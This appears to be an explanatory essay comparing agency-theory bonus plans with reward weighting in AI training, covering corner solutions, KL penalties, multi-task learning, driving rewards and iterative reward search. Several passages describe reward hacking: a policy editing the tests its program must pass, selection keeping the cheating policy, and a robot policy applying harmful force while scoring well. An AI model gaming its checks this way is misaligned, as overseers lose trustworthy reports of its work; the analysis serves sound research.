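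Holmstrom and Milgrom use diminishing returns of this kind to explain who owns a business's assets. Someone running a shop can attend to today's sales or to the shop's long-term value, which is hard to measure. In their model, an employee paid any bonus on sales neglects the shop's value, so the firm does best to pay a fixed wage. An owner earns from sales and also keeps the shop's value, so she has a reason to attend to both. They cite fast-food chains, which at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives on sales or profit.

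Sometimes the company chooses the corner, where the manager puts no effort into service. Suppose she dislikes even the first moment of service, at a marginal cost of 0.1. If the weight on the customer score is below 0.1, she provides no service. A higher weight makes her pay depend on luck in the score, and the company has to compensate her for that risk. With ρσ² at 3, as before, the compensation is at least ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 0.015, however little service the company wants. If a little service is worth less than that, the company does better to pay for none.

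An employer who wants both tasks done can also make the reward for each depend on success at the other. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, consider activities that are substitutes for the agent but complements for the principal, who values each one more when the agent also does the other. They find that the contract must make the agent see the activities as complements too, by giving large rewards only for success on several dimensions together. The contract is typically nonmonotone, so a better result on one measure can lower the agent's pay.

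Paying a manager only when two tasks both succeed encourages her to balance her effort, but a slightly smaller bonus can make her stop working on both. Suppose her efforts on the tasks, e₁ and e₂, are each between 0 and 1 and equal her chances of success, and the two successes are independent. Her cost is ½(e₁ + e₂)², and the company pays a bonus b only if she succeeds at both. For any given total effort, she does best to divide it equally. If she puts e into each task, her expected net gain is (b − 2)e², so a bonus of 2.1 gets her full effort on both tasks and a bonus of 1.9 gets no effort on either.

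*Multitask principal-agent problems* (Bond and Gomes, 2009) finds a similar fragility in a model of a manager who oversees several projects. Under the best incentive schemes, small changes in the underlying conditions can make the manager's effort collapse. The paper also identifies "excessive concentration" as a source of misallocated effort across tasks. Some versions of the effort model therefore predict abrupt changes and neglected tasks, so finding these in AI training is not evidence that it differs from management.

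### Why a weighted sum favours extremes

A policy in training can give up score on one term to gain it on another, even though it has no fatigue. Suppose it can answer a prompt with one of three outputs. Output X scores 1 on the first term and 0 on the second, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores 0.45 on both. Neither X nor Y beats Z on both terms.

If the first term has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the totals are w for X, 1 − w for Y, and 0.45 for Z. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes Z the best output. If Z scored 0.6 on both terms, it would have the highest total whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6.

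This happens because a policy's expected reward is an average of its outputs' totals, and an average can't exceed the largest total. The policy can therefore always reach the maximum by giving a single output every time. On a graph with one term on each axis, the outputs are points, and the average scores that a policy can achieve fill the smallest convex region containing those points. A weighted sum is always highest at one of the region's corners, or along an edge if there is a tie. Z is not a corner at 0.45, because it lies below the straight line from X to Y, but it becomes one at 0.6, where it lies above the line.

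A policy that gives X and Y half the time each averages 0.5 on both terms, which is better than Z, so never choosing Z loses nothing on average. But every output from this policy fails completely on one term or the other. If the terms are correctness and brevity, half of the users get a short wrong answer and the other half get a right answer of maximum length, whereas Z might be a partly right answer of medium length. The objective doesn't favour an even mixture either. At equal weights, the mixture scores the same as X or Y alone, and at w = 0.51 only X is optimal.

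A manager whose cost depends only on total effort has the same problem. For a given total, her possible scores form a straight line from all profit to all customers, and a weighted sum selects one end. If the marginal cost of each task rises with the effort spent on that task, the line becomes an arc that bulges outward, and each ratio of weights selects a different point on it. The bulge comes from her costs, whereas in training without a penalty, a compromise can win only if some output is good enough on both terms, as Z is at 0.6.

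Even if the best policy switches abruptly from one answer to another on each prompt, its average behavior can change gradually with the weights. Suppose that shortening an answer always raises its brevity score by 0.5 and lowers its chance of being right by an amount spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. With weights of 0.3 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the best policy shortens the answer wherever the loss is below one sixth, which is about 17% of prompts. Doubling the weight on brevity raises this to 33%. A developer who looks only at averages across prompts would see the smooth response that the effort model predicts.

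Training may also miss a compromise that has the highest weighted score. Suppose Z scores 0.6 on both terms and the weights are equal, so that Z is the best output, but the policy initially produces Z only once in a million samples. At that rate, a run that samples 16 answers to this prompt at each of 1,000 steps has about a 1.6% chance of ever sampling Z.

### What a KL penalty does to the three outputs

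The factor exp(R/β) in the best policy under a KL penalty never rules an output out, but it doesn't favour compromises either.

Suppose the reference model gives X, Y and Z equal probability, Z scores 0.45 on both terms, and each term has a weight of 0.5. The totals are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. At β = 0.1, the best policy outputs Z about 23% of the time, and the other 77% of its outputs score zero on one of the terms. At β = 0.01, Z's share is about 0.3%. A stronger penalty raises Z's share toward one third, its share in the reference model, but never above it.

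If the reference model already favours the compromise, the penalty does more to preserve it. Suppose the reference model gives Z 90% of the time and X and Y 5% each. The best policy then gives Z about 85% of the time at β = 0.1, but only about 6% of the time at β = 0.01. The same penalty that restrains overoptimization can therefore preserve a balance the model had before this stage of training, if β is large compared with the differences in reward.

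The effort model's interior solution depends much less on where the manager starts. If each task has its own rising marginal cost, a given set of weights leads her to choose the same efforts whatever she was doing before the bonus plan.

### Searching for balanced solutions

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have studied this limit on weighted sums in detail. Their networks usually make one fixed prediction for each input, so they can't mix two outputs as a language model can. They also minimize losses (measures of error) instead of maximizing rewards, but the geometry is the same.

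*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the problem with two invented losses. Each is zero at its own target point and rises towards 1 with distance from it. At either target, one loss is 0 and the other about 0.98. Halfway between the targets, both are about 0.63. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.49 at a target and 0.63 in the middle, so the weighted sum ranks either target above the compromise, as it ranked X and Y above Z. In 100 runs with different weights, Lin and colleagues got only extreme solutions.

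Their own method divides the possible trade-offs into sectors and confines each run to one of them. Within its sector, a run looks for steps that improve every task. Ten such runs found solutions spread along the whole trade-off curve. Each run first had to move into its sector, and runs that skipped this stage missed the solutions near the ends of the curve.

On real data, Lin and colleagues found that weighted sums could produce compromises after all. They trained a network to estimate the position and orientation of a camera on a car. As the weight on position rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 0.75, the position error fell from 9.9 metres to 7.8 and then 7.6, while the orientation error rose from 2.18° to 2.31° and then 2.62°. Their own method still did somewhat better. Its middle run beat the equal-weight run on both measures, with errors of 7.7 metres and 2.16°.

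*Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* (Mahapatra and Rajan, 2021) lets the developer specify the balance between the final losses directly, whereas an ordinary weight only multiplies a gradient. If the preferences for two tasks are 2 and 1, the method looks for a solution on the Pareto front at which the first loss is half the second. If it reaches the front at a different ratio, it moves along the front towards the requested one, letting some losses rise on the way.

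*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* analyses mathematically when weights fail, using a linear network in which several tasks share one layer. If that layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best result at once, and training with any positive weights will achieve this. With only one unit, the achievable results form a set of curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a valley where the surfaces meet. A weighted sum can't select such a point, just as it couldn't select Z at 0.45, and for the same reason.

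The paper also tests this on predicting the forces in three joints of a robot arm. It fits 100,000 models with randomly chosen weights, and their results cluster near solutions that favour one or two of the tasks. Two gradient-based methods find more balanced solutions. The theory covers only linear networks whose shared layer has one unit, or one unit fewer than the number of tasks, so it doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in large language models. If balanced solutions disappear mainly when a network is too small for its tasks, larger networks may be less affected.

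As a remedy, *Revisiting Scalarization* also suggests training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input. The pair's average losses then lie on the straight line between the two networks' results, which fills in the valleys. Developers could do the same with language models, but on prompts where one model gives X and the other gives Y, users would again get an output that fails on one of the terms.

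*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* reports contrary evidence. In its main experiment, networks learned to translate English into both French and Chinese. The experimenters set the weights by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, and the results formed a smooth trade-off curve. Specialized optimizers reached only points on that curve. In most runs with these optimizers, the weights they set automatically hardly changed during training.

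A further experiment paired French with Romanian, which had far fewer examples. Sampling shares of roughly 30% and 70% gave the best results on new text in both languages, so there was no trade-off. In the French and Chinese experiment, deeper networks also improved results in both languages. A network four times as deep trained about as fast as the original did with a specialized optimizer, so the extra computation helped more when used for depth than for the optimizer.

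The paper cites a theorem that, when every loss is convex, every point on the Pareto front can be reached with some set of weights. *Revisiting Scalarization* replies that the theorem does not explain the paper's experimental results, because the losses of modern neural networks are not convex. It accepts those results and calls for a theory that would explain them. The two papers are compatible, since *Revisiting Scalarization* shows that weights can miss balanced solutions, and the first paper's experiments show that they often don't.

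Results also vary in later experiments with language models. Lu and Jiang's summarizer gave up most of its coverage, which brought it close to a corner solution. The larger model in Liu and colleagues' length experiment did not come close to one, because many problems had answers that were both right and short enough, as when Z scores 0.6 or more.

### Attributes left out of the reward

A developer can also cause a corner solution by leaving something out of the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a principal who values several attributes of the world and an AI system whose reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource. Any of the resource that supports an omitted attribute could instead increase a rewarded one, so fully optimizing the reward drives every omitted attribute to its minimum.

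Suppose two attributes, s₁ and s₂, cannot be negative, and the resource limits them to s₁² + s₂² ≤ 1. The outer boundary of the achievable set is an arc that bulges outward, so a reward with equal weights on both attributes is highest where each is about 0.71. A reward that puts weight only on s₁ is highest at s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0. Here s₂ falls to zero because it has no weight in the reward, not because of the shape of the achievable set.

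The damage may not appear at first. Suppose the principal's satisfaction is √s₁ + √s₂ and both attributes start at 0.5, which leaves some of the resource unused. Satisfaction is then 1.41. The system can raise s₁ to 0.87 without reducing s₂, which raises satisfaction to 1.64. To raise s₁ further, it has to cut s₂, and by the time s₁ reaches 1, satisfaction has fallen to 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which continued optimization of an incomplete reward makes the principal's utility arbitrarily low.

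The result resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a homeowner whose contractor gives up all courtesy for a small punctuality bonus. In both models, the loss depends on competition for a limited resource. A fixed KL penalty creates no such competition, so an attribute left out of the reward changes only if it is correlated with the reward. For example, if long answers are more often polite, a reward for brevity will reduce politeness.

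Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to limit the loss. The reward can refer to the full state of the world, including attributes whose value to the principal the designer hasn't specified, so that the system can keep those attributes from changing. Or the principal can revise the reward as the system runs, before the loss on one attribute exceeds the gain on another. Employers make this kind of revision when they rewrite a bonus plan after seeing how it has affected customers.

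### Changing the formula

When the reward already contains the right terms, a developer who wants a balanced output can change how the reward combines them. The result depends on whether the developer applies the new rule to each output's scores or to the policy's average scores. The table shows what different rules select when the outputs are X (1, 0), Y (0, 1) and Z (0.45, 0.45), with any weights set equal.

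| Rule | Applied to each output | Applied to average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | X, Y or any mixture of them | X, Y or any mixture of them |
| Add the square roots of the scores | Z | Half X, half Y |
| Cap each score at 0.45, then add | Z | Any policy that averages at least 0.45 on both terms |
| Maximize the lower of the two scores | Z | Half X, half Y |
| Maximize term 1, with at least 0.3 on term 2 | Z | 70% X, 30% Y |

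Every rule except plain addition selects the compromise Z when the developer applies it to individual outputs. The same rules accept mixtures of X and Y when the developer applies them to averages, because an average doesn't show whether each output was acceptable. A developer who wants every output to be acceptable on both terms therefore has to change the reward for each output. A rule on averages may be the right choice for a goal such as dividing recommendations between two subjects.

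**Diminishing returns.** Taking the square root of each term's score makes an extra point worth less as the score rises. The square root of 0.45 is about 0.67, so with equal weights Z now totals 0.67, while X and Y still total 0.5. Z stays best as long as the weight on the first term is between about 0.33 and 0.67. Diminishing returns had a similar effect on the manager, who divided her time nine to one once each score became the square root of her attention.

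A transform of this kind has no useful effect on a term that is always 0 or 1, as checks of correctness often are, because it can only change the distance between the two values. A developer can instead transform the average, for example by maximizing w₁ log E[r₁] + w₂ log E[r₂]. If only X and Y are available and the weights add up to 1, the best policy then gives X with probability w₁. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 yield 70% X and 30% Y, so the weights now set the share of each instead of determining which one the policy always gives. The logarithm reduces the influence of each term's gradient as that term's average rises, much like the methods that shift weight away from mastered terms.

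Under a cap, raising a term's score past a set level earns no further reward. If the developer caps both terms at 0.45, Z earns the maximum on both, so it wins at any positive weights. With a higher cap, Z wins over a narrower range of weights. At a cap of 0.6, it wins only if each weight is below 0.75.

Capping one term may redirect training to the other term but fail to redirect a manager, because effort is costly to her. Consider the manager whose cost of effort is ½(e₁ + e₂)², with weights of 0.3 on profit and 0.1 on customers. Without a cap, she puts 0.3 into profit. If the company stops paying for profit beyond 0.2, she reduces her effort to 0.2. Her marginal cost of effort is then 0.2, but serving customers would earn her only 0.1 per unit, so the cap reduces her total work without helping customers. She starts serving them only if the company sets the cap on profit below 0.1. Training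 has no such cost of effort, so once one term reaches its cap, differences in the other decide which outputs the step reinforces.

A floor does the reverse by withholding reward from any output that scores below a minimum on some term. The conditional length reward is one example. If outputs must score at least 0.4 on both terms to earn anything, only Z qualifies. But if the developer sets both floors at 0.5, none of the three qualifies, so every total is zero and the training step has nothing to reinforce.

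**Constraints.** The last row of the table sets a minimum score on the second term instead of letting the policy trade it against the first. If every output must score at least 0.3 on the second term, Y and Z both qualify, and Z scores higher on the first term. At a minimum of 0.5, only Y qualifies, and the policy gives up the first term completely. A constraint thus protects one term regardless of the weights, but it can make the policy sacrifice the other if the developer sets the minimum higher than a good compromise can meet.

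A developer can impose the constraint on the average by giving the second term an adjustable weight λ, raising it while the average is below 0.3 and lowering it while the average is above. With a weight of 1 on the first term, X totals 1 and Y totals λ, so the best policy gives only X when λ is below 1 and only Y when λ is above 1. The desired mixture is optimal only at λ = 1, where every mixture ties, so λ and the policy may swing back and forth. A KL penalty can steady them. If X and Y are the only options, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1, the 70:30 mixture is the single best policy when λ is about 0.92.

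Employers use constraints too, though often for a different reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe constraints as substitutes for performance incentives, since an employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by removing something that competes with it. They assume that banning an activity, such as personal phone calls at the office, is easier than monitoring how much of it goes on. Such rules should be strictest where the employer can't measure the main work well. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom during the day than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives her a reason to sell.

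A developer can also rule out some exploits without scoring them. If a model earns its reward by editing the tests that its program has to pass, the developer can make the test file read-only. This removes one extreme output, and the policy has to choose among the rest. It works only for exploits that the developer has thought of and can block. A ban can't make an answer courteous, for example, just as the homeowner couldn't make a contractor courteous by forbidding telephone calls.

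## How the weights are chosen

A developer who puts 0.3 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity does not necessarily care three times as much about correctness, though people often read scorecards that way. The employer who valued profit and customer satisfaction equally still paid less for customer satisfaction because it was hard to measure, and such noise is only one reason a bonus weight can differ from what an employer values. The connection between weights and values is even weaker in AI training, because developers usually try several sets of weights and keep whichever trains the best system.

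### Bonus weights in agency theory

Each measure in the earlier example responded to one task, but measures in real companies overlap, and some respond to work that does the company little good. In 1994, Feltham and Xie studied measures that fail to reflect a manager's whole contribution to the company's value. A manager paid on such measures spends effort on less valuable tasks that improve her evaluation and neglects more valuable ones. Accounting researchers call the fit between measures and the company's value "congruity."

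An employer can allow for a poor fit when setting the weights. Let Mᵢⱼ be the number of points that a unit of effort on task j adds to measure i. That unit then earns the manager w₁M₁ⱼ + w₂M₂ⱼ + …, and if her cost is ½‖e‖² (half the sum of her squared efforts), she chooses exactly that much effort. In matrix form, e = Mᵀw. The employer gains b·e from her work, where b lists what a unit of effort on each task is worth, but has to compensate her for the toil and the risk. The best weights therefore maximize

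b·e − ½‖e‖² − ½ρ wᵀVw,

where V is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances. Substituting e = Mᵀw and setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (MMᵀ + ρV)⁻¹Mb.

Suppose that a unit of work on the product and a unit of work on service are each worth 0.4 to the firm. Customer satisfaction responds only to service. Profit responds to work on the product and, three quarters as strongly, to service, because well-served customers come back. If the manager doesn't mind risk, the best weights are 0.4 on profit and 0.1 on customer satisfaction. She then puts 0.4 units into each task, since a unit of service earns her 0.3 through profit and 0.1 through customer satisfaction. With the noise from the earlier example (ρσ² of ⅓ for profit and 3 for customer satisfaction), the best weights become about 0.36 and 0.03. The weight on profit is then almost eleven times the weight on customer satisfaction, even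 though the firm values the two kinds of work equally.

If profit responded to service as strongly as to work on the product, and risk again didn't matter, the weight on profit would stay at 0.4 and the weight on customer satisfaction would fall to zero. Profit would be more sensitive to the manager's work but would carry no more weight. *Balancing Performance Measures* (Datar, Kulp and Lambert, 2001) shows that this can happen whenever a manager has several kinds of action to choose from. In their model, the best contract balances congruity against the risk it puts on the manager.

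An employer can value a measure and still give it zero weight, as with the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

An outsider could work back from the weights in the example to the two values of 0.4 if she also knew M, the noise and the manager's attitude to risk and effort, but she couldn't do it from the weights alone. In agency theory, then, bonus weights depend on what the employer values, how the manager will respond and how well the measures work.

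### Train, inspect, try again

The employer in the economic model calculates the manager's response before announcing the plan. A developer can rarely predict how a given set of reward weights will affect training, so she trains a policy, inspects its behaviour, changes the weights, and starts again from the same initial AI model. She keeps the best result at the end. Engineers call this process hyperparameter search.

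*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes the problem as choosing a reward function R to maximize

E[F(A(R))],

where A is the training procedure that turns a reward into a policy, and F is the score by which the designer judges that policy. The developer's values belong in F. The reward R is whatever makes the procedure A produce a policy that scores well on F. The employer's problem has the same structure, since she also picks weights for the sake of the behaviour that they produce. But she works out the response from a theory, and the developer measures it.

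A developer might therefore care ten times as much about correctness as about brevity and still choose equal weights, because those weights trained the best assistant. Sometimes different weights give nearly the same results. In the experiments described earlier, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often a model's answers ran over the limit, so a published weight may be the first one the developer tried.

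Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how difficult such a search can be. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena like those in video games. It also had to keep a marker in view 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The agent received a penalty for each lapse, and the researchers tried seven sizes for each type of penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

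| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at reaching the goal |
| Marker and terrain | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at reaching the goal |
| Marker, terrain and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at reaching the goal |

In the second search's two successful runs, the heavier penalty was 20 times the lighter one in one run and 4 times in the other. The experimenters wanted the same behaviour both times, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much they cared about terrain relative to the marker. The third search may have failed because seven sizes were too few, because training was unreliable, or because no weighted sum favours the balanced policy they wanted.

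Roy and colleagues propose that the designer specify how often each requirement must be met and let the algorithm set the weights, adjusting each penalty during training like the weight λ described earlier. A requirement such as "off the forbidden terrain 99% of the time" describes what the designer wants, and anyone can check it. The resulting weight doesn't offer this, since a requirement that the agent takes a long time to learn can build up a very large penalty regardless of its importance. Their method normalizes the penalties to stop this from destabilizing training.

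### Anticipation and selection

A manager learns her bonus plan before she starts work, and she may expect the company to revise it. Suppose the plan pays her 0.3 for each point of profit above a target, and the company raises next year's target by a third of a point for every point she earns this year. An extra point now earns her 0.3 but costs her 0.1 next year, so with the simple cost function she cuts her effort from 0.3 to 0.2. Economists call this the ratchet effect. She might also argue with her employer about the new target or threaten to leave.

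A policy in a hyperparameter search is not in a comparable position, because the developer discards it and restarts from the original model. Nothing it learned carries over to the next run. The training algorithm updates the policy's parameters only in response to scores from the current run, and holding back would lower those scores. A capable language model might know from its training data how developers tune rewards, and might behave differently as a result, but the current run would still push against that behaviour whenever it lowered the reward.

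Selection creates a different problem, because F becomes a second objective. Suppose eight policies are equally good, and their scores on F differ only through random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring policy will on average look about 2.8 points better than it is. Repeating the evaluation reduces that error, but it doesn't help when a policy has found an exploit. If one of the eight policies edits the tests that its program has to pass, and the developer compares the policies on the same editable tests, she will keep the one that cheats, even if no policy anticipated her choice. She needs a selection score whose faults differ from those of the reward.

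### What driving rewards imply about crashes

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications, dating up to about 2020, that used reinforcement learning to train driving systems. Eight research groups told them how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the system drove.

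To see what such weights would mean as statements of value, Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points. A car can stay parked, or it can set out and either arrive or crash halfway. If G is the total reward for a trip, there may be some probability p of arriving at which setting out scores exactly as well as staying parked:

G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

One of the systems learned to turn at intersections. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision, and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. If a successful turn takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds, arriving is worth 0.8 in total, crashing halfway −10.1, and staying parked −1. Attempting the turn and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is about 0.83, or roughly five successful turns for each crash. Since a turn covers about 20 metres, a car that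 crashed every 110 metres would score about the same as one that never moved.

The other rewards were effectively no stricter. Of the nine that allowed the comparison, seven scored a trip that ended in a crash higher than staying parked, although one of these was for a racing video game. Under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about once per kilometre and still score as well as one that stayed parked. Knox and colleagues calculate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate they estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

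A lenient crash penalty can serve a purpose in training, so it doesn't show that the researchers cared so little about crashes. A policy that still drives badly may respond to a heavy penalty by learning not to move. The penalty that works best therefore depends on how well the policy already drives. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a difficulty but don't think it excuses the rewards. They recommend that designers write down a fixed true reward and add any temporary encouragement separately. The penalty for a collision could start low and rise to its true level as the policy improves.

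They also suggest expressing every term in money, which would remove the need for weights between different units. Some of the necessary figures exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when weighing safety against cost. If a developer took her weights from figures like this and refused to change them when a training run went badly, the weights would represent how much each outcome is valued.

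### Rewards that suit one algorithm

If developers choose a reward by its results, the choice may depend on the algorithm that produced those results. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small simulated world where an agent has to eat as often as possible. Food and water are in different corners of a grid. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can't eat until it has drunk. Its true score is the number of time steps on which it isn't hungry.

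A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried nine possible values for each number and removed combinations that plainly rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents on each one with a simple learning algorithm, changed one setting of the algorithm, trained again, and compared the two rankings of the reward functions by true score. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

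| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (how much later rewards count) | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| The algorithm itself | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

How well a reward function worked in one setting barely predicted how well it would work in another. One reward function produced 232,055 hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes with one algorithm and 107 with another. The gap was smaller, but still large, in 30 further runs with each algorithm.

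Changing the discount factor can change both which behaviour earns the most reward and how easily an agent learns it, so a test that varies it can't separate the two effects. Varying the learning rate doesn't have this problem. The 107 reward functions used to compare algorithms had already passed a check that they rewarded the right behaviour in the easier layouts. Because this check removed the worst candidates, the rankings of the rest may look less related than they would over a wider range.

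Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design rewards for the same world. Each had an hour and could also choose the algorithm and its settings. They tried about four reward functions on average, and 53% of them submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

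Their mistakes are relevant to the idea that weights express values. Most participants (83%) set the numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, and −1 to being both, as the worst. Judging that quenching thirst mattered more than eating, this participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. These numbers seem reasonable as a description of how pleasant each state is, but the algorithm adds up reward over time, and the best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. A reward can therefore describe the value of single moments accurately and still be bad for training.

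### Letting a language model search

When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. Researchers have since given much of this work to language models. In Eureka, a system that inspired many others, a language model reads a description of a task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the best, and gives the language model a record of how each part of the reward changed during training so that it can revise the code.

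*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts Eureka and 13 other methods into a common framework called BIRD, and compares six of them on simulated robots with equal amounts of training. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed a check for errors. The policies trained with them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. All eight functions came from the same description of the goal, so the difference lay in how well each one worked for training.

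Later rounds of search brought smaller improvements. Most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and the language models mainly adjusted the coefficients instead of changing the terms. Human judgement about how to run the search was not very reliable either. The BIRD researchers tested 30 design choices, including some of their own ideas, and only four clearly helped.

They also checked whether the scores used to judge the policies were reliable. The simulated environments come with a hand-written reference reward. The language model doesn't see this reward during the search, but some methods use it to rank the trained policies. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated how natural the behaviour looked. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

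Only two people, both from the research team, rated the recordings, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The researchers wrote simple programs that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable scores. Nobody had trained the programs, so the fault must lie in the reference reward. The ratings show that a developer who selected policies by this reward would not have screened out the bad ones. They do not show that selection made the movements stranger, because nearly all the humanoid recordings got the lowest possible mark for naturalness.

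On another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from a recording, so a human or an AI system choosing between policies this way could easily favor the harmful one too.

### Checking weights against preferences

Training a policy for every candidate reward is slow, and it judges the reward by what one algorithm happens to learn. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, examine a check that needs no training. A person looks at pairs of trajectories (records of single attempts at the task) and picks the better one in each pair. The coefficient then measures how often the reward function makes the same choice:

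TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order oppositely. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

The invented assistant's four answers can serve as trajectories. Suppose a user ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst, with both right answers ahead of both wrong ones. Weights of 0.3 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity give the same order, so the coefficient is 1. Swapping the weights puts C ahead of B, so the reward agrees with the user on only five of the six pairs and the coefficient falls to 0.67. But the coefficient is also 1 whenever the weight on correctness is more than 0.65 times the weight on brevity. The user's ranking therefore rules out some weights but still allows a wide range,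 from nearly equal to a hundred to one, which more comparisons would narrow.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of recordings, which recording an expert preferred in each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each recording. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on that group's final weights touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other group. With so few people, the averages are very uncertain, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Tuning was laborious for both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

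That led them to a version of the coefficient that an optimizer can maximize directly. People then express their values through the comparisons, and the weights are estimates fitted to those comparisons. Weights fitted this way are closer to the usual reading of a scorecard than weights found by searching on training results. The check still covers only the recordings that people have compared, and a reward that agrees with every comparison may favour an exploit that none of those recordings contain. The check also can't show that an algorithm will learn well from the reward.

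### Companies that revise by trial and error

Companies also change their scorecards after seeing the results, so a search over reward weights may look like a faster version of ordinary management. In a field study by Ittner, Larcker and Meyer of a bonus plan at an international retail bank, summarized by Management And Accounting Web, supervisors could add factors that weren't on the scorecard, ignore measures that were, and change the criteria from one period to the next. The bank's effective weights, like a developer's, were therefore not a stable statement of what it valued. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

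A developer can, however, test rewards faster than a company can test bonus plans. In the BIRD study, a single search for a reward could train 40 policies. A company that revised its bonus plan once a year would need 40 years to try as many. It could try several plans at once in different branches, but the branches would have different managers and customers. A developer can start every run from a copy of the same model. Chance still makes the runs differ, which is why Booth and colleagues trained ten agents for each setting.

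The company also can't undo a failed trial. The bank's employees remembered how their supervisors had treated them and could take that into account under the next plan. Developers don't always start afresh either. Several of the methods in the BIRD framework start each new policy from an earlier one to save time, so a bad habit learned under the old weights may persist under the new ones. But the policy learned the habit because that behavior scored well at the time, whereas a manager may act a certain way this year to get a better plan next year.

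The contrast is weakest for very large models, because few developers could afford 343 full training runs to set three weights. They may tune the weights on a smaller model and reuse them, or make a single adjustment partway through. They then have to predict how the weights will affect training, as an employer has to predict how a manager will respond. Booth and colleagues' results give developers reason to doubt that weights that worked in one setting will work in another.

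## Whether the effort model still predicts behaviour

A defender of the comparison can still argue that a trained system only has to behave as if it divided limited effort among the qualities of its output. Wang and Huang develop this "as if" defence in the most detail.

### The as-if model

Their argument rests on five axioms, which they intended to be hard for any alignment researcher to deny.

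1. The quality of an output has N dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and N is at least 2.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, and K is smaller than N.
3. The system's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Resources are finite, so the efforts e₁, …, e_N add up to no more than a budget B.
5. Tools interact. A system with T tools has at least T + αT(T−1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of tool pairs with meaningful interactions.

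The axioms don't specify how effort produces quality, so the model adds a production function for each dimension of quality, qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ). Each gᵢ starts at zero and always rises with effort, with diminishing returns. The functions are separable, so effort on one dimension doesn't affect quality on any other.

In their notation, wᵢ is what the principal truly values and rᵢ is the weight in the reward. The system chooses efforts to maximize Σ w̃ᵢgᵢ(eᵢ) within the budget, where

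w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1−λ)wᵢ if the reward covers quality i, and w̃ᵢ = (1−λ)wᵢ if it does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's own values, drives the system. The budget B replaces the manager's cost of effort, much as *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* limits its agent with entropy regularization, a reward for keeping outputs varied. If every quality gets some effort, the system divides its effort so that w̃ᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) is the same for all of them.

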